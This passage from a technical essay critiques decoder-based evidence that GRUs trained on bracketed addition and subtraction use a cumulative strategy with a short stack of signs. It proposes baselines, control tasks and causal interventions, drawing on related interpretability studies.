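| Brackets left to close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mode | + | + | - | - | - | - | + | + | - | - | - | - | + |

The bracket count starts at the bracket after the minus, then goes up at each further opening bracket and down at each closing one. It always equals the height of the short stack. Being inside a minus scope is different from being in minus mode: at the 3, the network is inside a minus scope, but the mode is plus because two minuses cancel.

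Hupkes reports that nearly all the networks represent the first feature and that the error on the bracket count is very low. The dissertation doesn't give exact figures, but it plots the best and average scores of the 20 GRUs and 20 LSTMs on L1 through L9, on axes from 0.9 to 1. Other decoders, whose scores it doesn't plot, could also recover whether a symbol lies inside a second or deeper minus scope. Unlike the comparison of the running total with the bracket value, these results cover many networks, so they can't be peculiar to the best GRU.

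The plots label both scores "binary accuracy", which is an odd measure for a count. It probably means the share of symbols at which the decoder's prediction is correct when rounded to a whole number.

The scores may be high partly because the minus-scope feature changes less often than the mode, which would make it easier to decode. In the example above, it changes twice and the mode changes four times. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) decoded nesting depth from Transformers trained on strings that interleave several kinds of bracket. Their decoders were more accurate when there were more kinds of bracket, which they attribute to the depth of each kind changing less often.

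### One unit or many?

In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues suspected from plots of the best GRU that its tenth unit might track the scope of a minus. They used the decoders to check whether a single unit carries this information. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM, the minus-scope decoder gave large weights to several units, which made the information look spread out. But when they tested each unit alone, by setting all the decoder's other weights to 0, one unit in each network predicted the feature almost perfectly.

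The two findings are compatible. If several units carry the same information, a decoder can spread its weights over all of them even though one would be enough. A unit that varies little also needs a large weight to have any effect, so the size of a weight is a poor measure of importance. Hupkes suggests that the extra units could be left over from earlier attempts to solve the task during training, make the network more robust, or have other functions related to minus scope.

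The masking test is more reliable for units that pass than for units that fail. The decoder's weights were fitted together, so when only one is kept, that weight and the constant may put the threshold in the wrong place and give an informative unit a low score. Fitting a new decoder to each unit would show how many units carry the feature on their own.

Hupkes's (2019) lecture slides, *Interpretation of Neural Networks*, credit the masking test to a 2017 workshop paper by Hupkes and Zuidema. The dissertation also points to a similar result in a much larger network, where Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that two units largely handled information about whether a distant noun was singular or plural (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*).

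Masking changes the decoder but not the network, so it doesn't show that the network relies on the unit. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, removed a decoded direction for stack depth from small Transformers, and the share of fully correct sequences fell to nearly 0%. Hupkes doesn't report a comparable test for the minus-scope unit.

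### Minus scope in the gates

Hupkes also trained decoders on the gates of the best GRU. The decoders recovered the two minus-scope features much better than they recovered the mode, and the update gate was more informative than the reset gate for every feature tested. No single gate value predicted minus scope well. Hupkes finds this unsurprising, because a hidden unit can influence all the gates while each gate value acts on only one hidden unit, so information must be spread over many gates to affect the whole network.

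The GRU's equations make some of this almost inevitable, because every gate value depends on the entire previous hidden state. If one hidden unit strongly encodes minus scope, that information reaches every gate that gives the unit a substantial weight, whether or not it is useful there.

The low score for the mode is harder to explain, because the mode is easy to decode from the hidden state. In Hupkes's view, the difference supports the refined hypothesis, since the network would compute the mode from the minus-scope features. But a cumulative network has to use the mode itself when a number arrives, and gates are an obvious way to treat the same number differently in the two modes. Since the mode matters only at those steps, a decoder fitted to every symbol might miss its effect on the gates. A better test would decode the mode from the gates only when a number arrives.

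### Would a full stack give the same scores?

Hupkes concludes that the networks approximate the cumulative strategy with a shortcut that uses a stack only after a minus. Hupkes argues that this short stack, unlike the full stack, requires tracking the scope of minus signs. However, a network can contain information that its procedure doesn't require, and the full stack contains both features.

A symbol lies inside a minus scope exactly when the full stack contains at least one minus. Suppose a network has one unit per stack position, set to 1 if the position holds a minus and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder can add up these units and classify the symbol as inside when the sum is above 0.5, so a high score for this feature doesn't favour the short stack over the full one. The design in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* uses the same kind of weighted sum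 to detect whether a stack is empty.

The bracket count is a somewhat better test. It equals the height of the short stack, which a linear decoder can read by adding up the occupied positions. On a full stack, it is the number of signs from the oldest minus upwards. After the opening `( 0 - ( 10 - ( 3`, the full stack holds + - +, so the count is 2. A linear decoder would have to count a plus only if a minus came before it, so here it would count the last plus but not the first. Fixed weights for each position and sign can't do this in every case.

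They can come close, because as long as no plus sits above a minus, the bracket count equals the number of minuses on the full stack. If all bracketings are equally likely and half the operators are minuses, a decoder that counted those minuses would be exactly right at 96% of the symbols in L5 expressions and 86% in L9. A fitted decoder might do better. Scores above 0.9 on L9 are therefore only weak evidence for the short stack.

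How the network stores its stack also matters, because Hupkes's decoders read the hidden state. In the LSTM design just mentioned, the memory cell holds the whole stack and only the newest item passes into the hidden state, so the decoders could miss an older minus. The good scores for LSTMs are evidence against a full stack stored this way.

### Is it enough to count?

The dissertation's concluding chapter goes further than its chapter on arithmetic. It describes the networks as taking a shortcut in which they "count the number of embedded minus signs", which doesn't require an elaborate stack. The two chapters don't quite agree, since the strategy in the arithmetic chapter still uses a stack of signs, though a short one.

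A count of minuses isn't enough for a perfect solver. Consider these two expressions:

- ( 0 - ( 10 - ( ( 3 + 5 ) + 6 ) ) ), which equals 4
- ( 0 - ( 4 + ( ( 3 - 5 ) + 6 ) ) ), which equals -8

After the 5, both expressions have a running total of -2 and a mode of plus. In both, two minuses apply to the 5, three brackets must close before the network is outside all minus scopes, and the remaining symbols are identical. Yet the 6 is added in the first expression and subtracted in the second, because once the bracket after the 5 closes, both minuses still apply in the first but only one does in the second. A solver therefore has to track where each minus stops applying, which it can do with a stack of signs.

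A network can do surprisingly well by storing only the height of the short stack, without storing the signs on it. At each closing bracket, it sets the mode to minus if the height is still above 0 and to plus otherwise. This procedure fails only when a bracket closes inside two nested subtractions, or any larger even number, and more numbers follow within the same subtracted part. For example, it incorrectly gives -8 for the first expression above.

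Such cases are rare in short expressions. Under the same assumptions as before, the height-only procedure gives every number the right sign in all expressions with up to four numbers, and in 98% of L5, 91% of L7 and 81% of L9 expressions. Only about 2% of the training expressions would expose its mistake. Its mean squared error on L9 would be about 55, roughly a quarter of that of the stackless solver that always resets the mode to plus.

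This procedure fits the main decoding results as well as the short stack does, because the height is the bracket count that Hupkes decoded, and a height above 0 means that the network is inside a minus scope. The networks may therefore manage without an elaborate stack, as the summary suggests, but the published scores don't establish this. They also don't establish the arithmetic chapter's conclusion that the networks store signs after a minus.

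The decoders for deeper minus scopes come closest to distinguishing these possibilities, since a network that keeps only the height loses track of the second minus when a bracket closes. Their scores would be informative only if they came from the symbols just after such a closing bracket, where the network still has a number to add or subtract. The two expressions above provide a simpler test that needs no decoder. A network that stores signs should output 4 and -8, while one that keeps only the height should output -8 for both.

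## What a decoding score shows without controls

Hupkes and colleagues treat high decoding scores as evidence for a strategy and low scores as evidence against it. A high score needs a baseline, because a decoder can sometimes do well on a network that has learned nothing. A low score is evidence against a strategy only if the decoder would detect the quantity in a network that encoded it.

The group compared decoding scores for the running total (0.95) and the bracket value (0.52), but published no scores from untrained networks or from the raw symbols. A calculation can partly make up for the missing raw-symbol scores.

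### What the symbols give away

Suppose a decoder could read every number in an expression but none of the operators. After $k$ numbers, the running total is

$$T_k = x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{k} s_i x_i,$$

where $s_i$ is +1 or -1. The first number always counts as positive. Every later number is in the right operand of at least one operator, so if plus and minus are equally common, its sign is equally likely to be either. Those terms average out to 0, and the best guess at the total is just $x_1$. Since all the numbers have the same variance, this guess explains $1/k$ of the variance of the total. That is half after two numbers and 11% at the end of an L9 expression, where the correlation is 1/3.

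The published correlations probably pool all 33 steps of an L9 expression, and the first number matters more at the early steps. If every way of splitting an expression in two is equally likely, the first number explains about 20% of the pooled variance, which gives a correlation of 0.44. The table extends the calculation to other quantities a decoder might read.

| What the decoder can read | Running total | Bracket value |
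| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Most recent number | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Running total | 1 | 0.38 |
| Running total and most recent number | 1 | 0.42 |
| Hidden state of the best GRU (published) | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The numbers alone can't produce a score near 0.95, so the network must have combined them with their signs. The 0.52 is less remarkable, because a decoder would already score 0.42 on the bracket value if the network kept a clean running total and stored the last number it read.

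The decoders for yes-or-no features need baselines too. On the same assumption, a decoder that always answered "plus" would get the cumulative mode right at 60% of the symbols in L9, 80% in L2 and 100% in L1. A decoder that repeated the last operator read would get 68% right in L9 and 90% in L2. The published score of 0.93 on L9 is therefore stronger evidence than the near-perfect scores on the shortest expressions.

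For minus scope, a constant guess of "outside" is correct at about 60% of the symbols in L9, about 75% in L5, and all of them in L1 and L2. Hupkes marks the score of this kind of guess in the plots for single units, but not in the plots that cover all 40 gated networks.

### Untrained networks

A stricter baseline is to fit the same decoder to an untrained network with random starting weights. Such a network already mixes the symbols it reads into a larger state, and that alone can make some features decodable.

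The closest published baseline comes from Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*. They trained LSTMs with 128 units on bracketed sums and differences of the digits 0 to 9, with every result taken modulo 10, so that only the remainder after division by 10 counts (3 - 7 gives 6). One network learned to output the value of the expression and another the depth of its syntax tree. A third learned to rewrite the expression with each operator in front of its operands. They then fitted regression decoders for value and depth to the hidden state after the last symbol, and did the same for an untrained LSTM. The scores are correlations:

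| Network | Value | Tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Trained on value | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Trained on tree depth | -0.03 | 1.00 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The untrained network in the first row scored higher on depth than the network trained on value, so the trained network's 0.70 is not evidence that it learned to track structure. Depth can probably be decoded without training because longer expressions tend to be deeper, and even a random network's state depends on how much input it has processed.

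The score for value, by contrast, rises from 0.01 to 0.97, so training must have produced it. The rewriting network reproduced expressions almost perfectly, so its state contained everything needed to work out their values, yet the value decoder scored only 0.02. The decoder evidently couldn't do the arithmetic by itself, which is what the Amsterdam group wanted from a linear decoder.

The 0.01 doesn't transfer directly to the Amsterdam task because Chrupała and Alishahi's expressions are evaluated modulo 10. Adding or subtracting a random digit modulo 10 makes all ten results equally likely, so the value of any expression with two or more numbers is uncorrelated with each single number, and the $1/k$ baseline disappears. An ordinary running total stays correlated with the first number, so an untrained GRU could score well above 0.01 on it. Chrupała and Alishahi also decoded only the final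 state, where the running total and the bracket value are equal, so their experiment gives no baseline for telling the two strategies apart.

There is still reason to expect a modest score from an untrained GRU. The Amsterdam networks' embeddings started within a small range, and a GRU responds almost linearly to small inputs, so its state is roughly a weighted sum of the symbols it has read. A linear decoder can reweight that sum, but it can't multiply a number by the sign that an earlier operator gives it. The decoder's score on the running total should therefore be at most the 0.44 available from the first number, which makes an untrained baseline unlikely to undermine the 0.95.

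The baseline matters more for the features related to minus scope. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) points out that the current nesting depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it is easy to decode from any state that roughly counts symbols. Depth also gives only the size of a stack, since two different kinds of bracket can be open in either order at the same depth. In a follow-up experiment, Jiang therefore decodes the contents of the stack at positions where the count carries no information about them. Hupkes's count of brackets left to close is related to nesting depth, so a probe on an untrained GRU might already decode it fairly well.

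*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. It takes its name from a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, and it collects cases in which decoders and other methods give plausible findings on random networks. It recommends a formal test against networks with random weights. Twenty random draws are enough, because if the trained network beats all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1/21, just under 5%. The Amsterdam group had 20 GRUs, so it could have used their 20 sets of starting weights for this test.

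*Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of Transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, reports that decoders fitted to an untrained model stayed within 0.008 of chance. But when the untrained model's score is well above chance, subtracting it from the trained model's score can mislead. Chrupała and Alishahi warn that a decoder may predict the same quantity from random and trained states in completely different ways, so it is better to report both scores.

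### Control tasks

An untrained network shows how well a decoder can score when the network has learned nothing. A control task keeps the trained network but replaces the target with one that the network is not expected to represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for decoders that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's states. In its control task, each word is assigned a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a decoder can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. The paper defines a decoder's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

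The linear decoder was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was only slightly better at the real task but much better at memorising. The linear decoder also had similar real-task scores on an untrained network (96.3%) and on the second layer of the trained model (96.6%), but its selectivity, the gap between its real and random scores, was 20.6 points on the former and 31.4 on the latter. It apparently relied more on recognising individual words when applied to the untrained network.

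This control would reveal little about the arithmetic networks if copied directly. It would give each of the 25 symbols a random value, and a linear decoder with 16 parameters can't memorise many of those. For a running total, a greater worry than memorisation is that the network keeps the signed numbers in separate units and the decoder adds them up.

A control for that could give each number's place in an expression a fixed random sign, for example plus for the first and fourth numbers and minus for the second and third. In ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), the four numbers contribute 5, -2, 3 and -7 to the running total, which goes through 5, 3, 6 and -1. Multiplying each contribution by its place's sign gives a control total that goes through 5, 7, 4 and -3. The control total changes at the same steps as the real total and depends on the same modes, but neither strategy computes it. The decoder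 should do about as well on both totals if the network stores the numbers separately, but badly on the control if the network has already added them together, because the decoder can't then separate them.

The mode and minus scope need a control for position, because the first and last symbols of an expression are always in plus mode and outside every minus scope. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. Its decoders separate successful from unsuccessful hidden states along a chain of reasoning, and success is more common at early positions. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Applying the shuffled control to L9 would show how much of the 0.93 for the mode comes from position alone. The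 running total averages 0 at every position, so position does not help decode it.

A control score may be high because the network's states help with the random task, even if the decoder isn't too powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based decoding method reached 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method learned little by itself. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a control score is due to the decoder alone. Similarly, a high score on the control total above would mostly be evidence about how the network stores its numbers.

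### Comparing rival hypotheses

Hupkes's dissertation mentions control tasks in a footnote, but it mainly addresses doubts about decoder power by comparing rival hypotheses using decoders of the same form. That comparison assumes the two targets are about equally easy to decode from a network that follows neither strategy.

In Chrupała and Alishahi's untrained LSTM, the decoding score is 0.80 for tree depth and 0.01 for value. If depth and value were rival hypotheses about that network, the decoding scores would favor depth, even though the network had learned nothing. That conclusion would be false despite both decoders being equally powerful.

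In the arithmetic study, the running total is the smoother target and the one that every successful network has to encode. The first number also makes the total easier to decode, as the table of baselines shows, although the most recent number makes the bracket value easier to decode. Running both decoders on untrained GRUs would show how much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 exists before training. This control wouldn't remove the total's advantage from the task itself, because only a trained network has to encode the total.

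Comparing two hypotheses also can't show that both are wrong. The decoder that scores higher may be picking up something that a third procedure also computes, and one such procedure closely fits the published scores.

### Could a number stack escape a linear decoder?

The low score for the bracket value is evidence against a stack of intermediate results only if a linear decoder could detect such a stack.

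GRUs can store information in ways that linear decoders miss almost completely. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. The larger networks used different directions of the hidden state for different positions in the sequence, so a linear decoder could find the symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, used the same directions for every position and distinguished the positions by scale, which was largest for the first symbol and smaller for each one after it. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations.

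Such a code has to be read by removing symbols one at a time. The network outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that output as its next input, and subtracts the symbol from its state, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. For the 64-unit networks, a linear decoder had an accuracy of 0.01 and a small neural network 0.04, while a decoder designed to remove the symbols one at a time reached 0.97. A decoder can therefore miss a code even if it is more flexible than a linear one.

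An onion code is suited to recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, and a stack needs the reverse order. In principle, a recursive network could shrink all its stored numbers whenever a bracket opens and enlarge them again when it closes. With a factor $\gamma$ below 1, the state would contain

$$c = v_k + \gamma v_{k-1} + \gamma^2 v_{k-2} + \cdots,$$

where $v_k$ is the current bracket value and the other terms are the stored results.

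This is unlikely in the arithmetic networks because the current bracket value would be the largest term, so a linear decoder should find it easily. With $\gamma = 0.4$, which Csordás and colleagues use in a toy model, and values that all have equal variance, the correlation between $c$ and $v_k$ is at least 0.92, far above the published 0.52. A linear decoder could still miss the stored numbers in such a code.

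The arithmetic networks also never receive their own output as input. When Csordás and colleagues removed that feedback, their 64-unit GRUs no longer learned onion representations, and the linear decoder's accuracy rose to 0.89. Precision further limits how many numbers a single unit can store. To keep 21 possible values distinct, each layer would have to be about 21 times smaller than the one above it. Seven stored numbers would then take about 31 bits, more than the 24 bits of precision in a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so the network would have to spread them over several units.

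The bracket-value decoder could miss a number stack for a much simpler reason, namely that the stack stores its results with their signs already applied. Suppose a network starts a new entry at each opening bracket, as in the recursive strategy, but adds or subtracts each number according to the cumulative mode. When a bracket closes, the network adds the last entry to the one before it. After the 3 in ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), its entries are 5, 0 and 1. The last entry is -2 + 3 = 1, whereas the bracket value is 2 - 3 = -1.

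The entries always add up to the running total, here 6, so a linear decoder could recover the total perfectly. The bracket value would decode poorly, because the newest entry has the opposite sign whenever the cumulative mode was minus when its bracket opened. If the newest entry always occupies the same units, the pooled correlation on L9 is

$$\frac{41}{75} \approx 0.55 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{41}{83} \approx 0.49,$$

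depending on whether all splits or all bracketings are equally likely. The published score of 0.52 lies between the two.

This match doesn't show that the GRU keeps a signed stack. The sum of the stack's entries is enough to solve the task, so the network doesn't need to store them separately, and other combinations of information could also produce 0.52. But a network with a stack of intermediate results could have produced both published scores, so the low score is evidence only against the recursive strategy exactly as Hupkes defined it, not against number stacks in general.

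Decoding the signed bracket value would distinguish the two possibilities. A network that keeps only the running total should score between 0.70 and 0.74 under the same assumptions, while one with a signed stack could score close to 1.

A more powerful, non-linear decoder for the ordinary bracket value would also help. A purely cumulative network's memory is the same after `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3` and `( 6 - ( ( 3 - 3`, so the decoder couldn't compute the bracket value from it. If the decoder could reliably tell such pairs apart, the network would have to be storing more than the cumulative strategy needs.

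## Whether the network uses what the decoder finds

A decoder measures what information the hidden state contains, not whether that information affects the network's answer. Hupkes acknowledges this in the dissertation's closing discussion: even with a very simple decoder, "it may be difficult to assess if there is a causal relationship" between the decoded information and the network's behaviour. Hupkes suggests intervening by changing the network's internal state partway through and seeing whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

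### Information that plays no part in the answer

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Given $x$, $y$ and $z$, its three hidden units are

$$u_1 = x + y, \qquad u_2 = x + y + z, \qquad u_3 = z,$$

and its output is $0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$. A decoder recovers $x + y$ perfectly from $u_1$, which suggests that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. But the output layer ignores $u_1$ and $u_3$. The network gets its answer from $u_2$, which sums all three numbers in one step.

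An intervention reveals the mistake. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units are 3, 6 and 3, and the network outputs 6. With inputs 4, 5 and 6, $u_1$ is 9. Suppose a researcher copies that 9 into $u_1$ while the network processes 1, 2 and 3. If the network added $z$ to $u_1$, it would now output 9 + 3 = 12, but it still outputs 6. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

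That network is hand-built, but trained networks also retain information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. In one condition, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A decoder could still tell past from present 78.4% of the time in an LSTM trained this way, compared with 80.4% in an LSTM trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Chance was 50%. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. When those vectors were initialized randomly, both scores fell to between 62% and 64%, still above chance.

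The same paper has a cleaner artificial task, in which a network decides whether two strings start with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. A decoder could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. When they varied the network from 10 to 600 units, smaller networks kept less of this information but did the task equally well.

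With only 15 units, the arithmetic networks have little room for information they don't use, and a successful solver has to encode the running total in some form. A total decodable at 0.95 is therefore unlikely to be a by-product. The decoder might still be reading a side copy, like $u_1$, while the network computes with a different code. By-products are a bigger concern for minus scope, because a network has to keep track of signs but not necessarily of how many brackets are left to close.

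### A test on one expression

The earlier example ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), whose value is -1, is enough to show how an intervention would work on the arithmetic networks. After the 3, the running total is 6 and the bracket value is -1. A researcher could pause the network at some point, edit one quantity in its hidden state and let it read the remaining symbols:

- After the 3, raise the running total by 4, from 6 to 10. A cumulative network then subtracts the 7 and answers 3.
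- After the 3, raise the bracket value by 4, from -1 to 3. A recursive network then adds the 7 to get 10, subtracts that from the stored 5 and answers -5.
- Just before the 7, flip the cumulative mode from minus to plus. A cumulative network then adds the 7 to 6 and answers 13.

The decoders provide a way to make these edits. If a decoder computes $\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$, the smallest change to the hidden state that raises the decoded value by $\delta$ is

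$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \delta \, \frac{\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{w}},$$

because then $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}' + b = \hat{y} + \delta$. To flip the mode, the researcher would move the state to the opposite side of the decoder's threshold, at the same distance from it.

An answer of 3 after the first edit would show that the decoded total affects the output by the right amount. It wouldn't rule out a recursive network, though, because the edit might have raised the network's stored 5 to 9. The finished bracket is worth 6, so the answer would again be 9 - 6 = 3.

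The edit to the bracket value distinguishes the strategies better. A recursive network's answer should go down by 4, because the bracket is subtracted. A cumulative network has no bracket value to change, so ideally its answer stays at -1. In practice, the bracket-value decoder probably picks up some of the running total, because the bracket value and the running total are positively correlated. Raising the decoded bracket value would then also raise the total, and therefore the answer.

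This works only inside a subtracted bracket. In ( 5 + ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), raising either the running total or the bracket value by 4 gives the same answer, 15. The edit must also leave the stored 5 unchanged. In ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), raising both the bracket value and the stored number by 4 would leave the running total at 6 and the answer at 9 - 10 = -1.

Flipping the mode before the 7 shows whether the network uses a mode, but not which one, because both strategies then give 13. The recursive strategy's mode is plus at that point, so flipping it gives -1 - 7 = -8 for the outer bracket and 5 - (-8) = 13 for the whole expression. Flipping the mode just before the 2 does separate the strategies, because the next minus reverses the cumulative mode but sets the recursive mode to minus regardless of its previous value. A cumulative network would then compute 5 + 2 - 3 - 7 = -3. A recursive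 one would compute -2 - 3 = -5 for the inner bracket, add 7 to get 2, and answer 5 - 2 = 3.

| Edit | Cumulative answer | Recursive answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | -1 | -1 |
| After the 3, raise the running total by 4 | 3 | Depends on which stored values change |
| After the 3, raise the bracket value by 4 | -1, if nothing else changes | -5 |
| Before the 7, flip the strategy's own mode | 13 | 13 |
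| Before the 2, flip the strategy's own mode | -3 | 3 |

A flip before the 2 could also produce an informative error. If the flip changed the most recently stored sign as well as the current mode, a cumulative network would also add the 7 and answer 11.

Testing one expression isn't enough, because the networks are only approximately right even without edits. A researcher would repeat the edits on thousands of expressions, vary $\delta$ from, say, -10 to 10, and plot the change in the answer against $\delta$. For the running total, the slope should be near 1 if the network uses what the decoder reads and near 0 if the decoder reads an unused copy. For the bracket value in a recursive network, the slope should be near 1 where the open bracket counts positively towards the answer and near -1 where it counts negatively. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much the answer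 changes when the state is disturbed in any way.

The 2016 and 2018 papers and the dissertation's arithmetic chapter report no test of this kind on the arithmetic networks. A 2017 workshop paper by Hupkes and Zuidema has "symbolic guidance" in its title, but Hupkes and colleagues cite it only for further decoder analysis, including analysis of the gates.

### Correcting a language model's states

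Hupkes and Zuidema did take part in an intervention study on a different network, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that predicts the next word of English text (Giulianelli, Harding et al., 2018, *Under the Hood*). After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model should rate "suggests" as more likely than "suggest", because "estimate" is singular. Decoders trained to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural showed that, in sentences the model got wrong, the information about number was often already corrupted at the subject.

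Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the model after the subject, compared the decoders' predictions with the correct answer, and changed the hidden states and memory cells slightly in the direction that reduced the decoders' error. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Decoders also became more accurate at later words, even when applied to the gates, which the researchers had not edited directly.

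The gains look less dramatic when counted in sentences. The percentages correspond to a rise from 32 to 35 correct out of 41 ordinary sentences, and from 261 to 279 out of 369 nonsense ones. The nonsense set is larger, so it gives better evidence that the decoded information affects the verb. The paper doesn't report edits towards the wrong grammatical number, which should have lowered accuracy, or random edits of the same size.

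A choice between two verb forms is also a lenient test, because any intervention that favours the right form counts as a success, whereas the arithmetic test requires the answer to change by a predicted amount. Still, the study shows that by 2018 the group could use its decoders to intervene on a recurrent network, and the arithmetic GRU is far smaller than that network.

### Swapping counts in recurrent networks

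*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) comes closest to the missing arithmetic test. Its GRUs and LSTMs read 1 to 20 item symbols followed by a trigger symbol, then had to produce one response symbol for each item. As in the arithmetic task, the training data did not include the intermediate quantity, which here is the count.

Grant and colleagues compared two programs for the task. One keeps a single count that goes up with each item and down with each response. The other keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they are equal. To test a program, they trained a rotation of the hidden state so that a few coordinates would hold one of the program's variables. They then copied those coordinates from one sequence into another and checked whether the network produced as many further responses as the program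 predicted. For example, if the network uses the single-count program, copying in a count of 5 during the response phase should make it produce five more responses and stop.

When items and responses had different symbols, the single count fitted the networks better than the two separate counts. The swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the count behaves more like a position on a scale than an exact number in a computer program. This suggests starting with small edits in the arithmetic networks, because raising the running total by 4 might work where raising it by 40 would not.

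Changing a single unit that decodes well, such as one of those that predicted minus scope, may not be enough to change the quantity it follows. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time, and the failures showed no regular pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single direction trained for the purpose worked 82.6% of the time.

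Wider GRUs also gave higher swap accuracies, even though narrower ones could do the task. Grant and colleagues suggest that with more dimensions, separate variables are more likely to lie at right angles, which a rotation requires. In a 15-unit network, the running total, the mode and the stored signs may well overlap, so a failed swap wouldn't necessarily mean that the network lacks the variable.

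### Two algorithms for the same task

Equally accurate networks can learn different algorithms, so a comparison based on one GRU may not hold for others. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained Transformers to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They considered four possible algorithms and predicted the results of decoding and intervention experiments for each.

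In their main intervention, they changed the first rearrangement in an input, then restored the original hidden states at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position. They measured how far this moved the model's output back towards the original answer. Restoring the earlier states has no effect if the algorithm has already moved the information to later positions, so each algorithm should produce a different pattern across layers and positions.

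The trained models fell into two groups. In one, each layer combined neighbouring stretches of the sequence into longer ones. In the other, the model first worked out the parity of the final order (whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps would produce it), then determined the rest of the order. Parity also decides each number's sign in the arithmetic task. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models updated the order one step at a time.

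The decoders and interventions sorted the models into the same groups. The models' errors also fit this grouping, since those that computed parity separately still got parity right on sequences too long for them to get the full order right. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models, one of the two families in the study, split roughly evenly between the two algorithms.

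The 20 arithmetic GRUs could have split in a similar way. Decoding and intervening on all of them would show whether the best one was typical. Li and colleagues caution that showing an algorithm's pattern is only a necessary condition for using that algorithm, since a different algorithm might predict the same pattern.

### Unnatural states

An edit can put a network in a state that no input would produce. The network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. The network might fail to give the predicted answer even though it uses the edited quantity, or it might give that answer for an unrelated reason.

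The simple edit based on decoder weights can change quantities other than the one it targets. Suppose one unit holds the running total plus the number of open brackets, $T + c$, and another holds $c$ alone. The decoder computes the total by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and -1. To raise the total by 4, the edit raises the first unit by 2 and lowers the second by 2. This gives the intended decoded total but also lowers the bracket count by 2, which may be why the network then gives a wrong answer. The researcher can avoid this by requiring the decoded count to stay the same, in which case the edit raises the first unit by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. This requires a decoder for every quantity the edit might disturb.

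Copying from another expression seems safer, because the copied values at least occur in practice. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that considering only interventions of this kind may be more natural for neural networks. A suitable source for the arithmetic test is the partial expression `( 9 - ( ( 2 - 3`, which has a running total of 10 and the same stored signs as `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3`.

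Copying the entire hidden state would prove nothing, because the network would just finish ( 9 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), whose value is 3 under any correct strategy. The researcher has to copy only the part thought to hold the running total. The edited state then mixes parts of two states and may be one the network never reaches naturally. To check, the researcher can measure how far it lies from the nearest state the network reaches on real expressions, and see whether any unit has left a GRU's normal range of -1 to 1.

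### When several algorithms fit one network

Even a perfectly successful intervention may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and different arrangements of logic gates can compute it. For example, one circuit can check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, while another can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

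The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every group of units as a possible location for each intermediate value. They tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed every interchange intervention, each in more than one location. They discuss several responses, including accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network, adopting stricter criteria, and requiring several kinds of evidence to agree. In the study by Li and colleagues, several kinds of evidence did agree.

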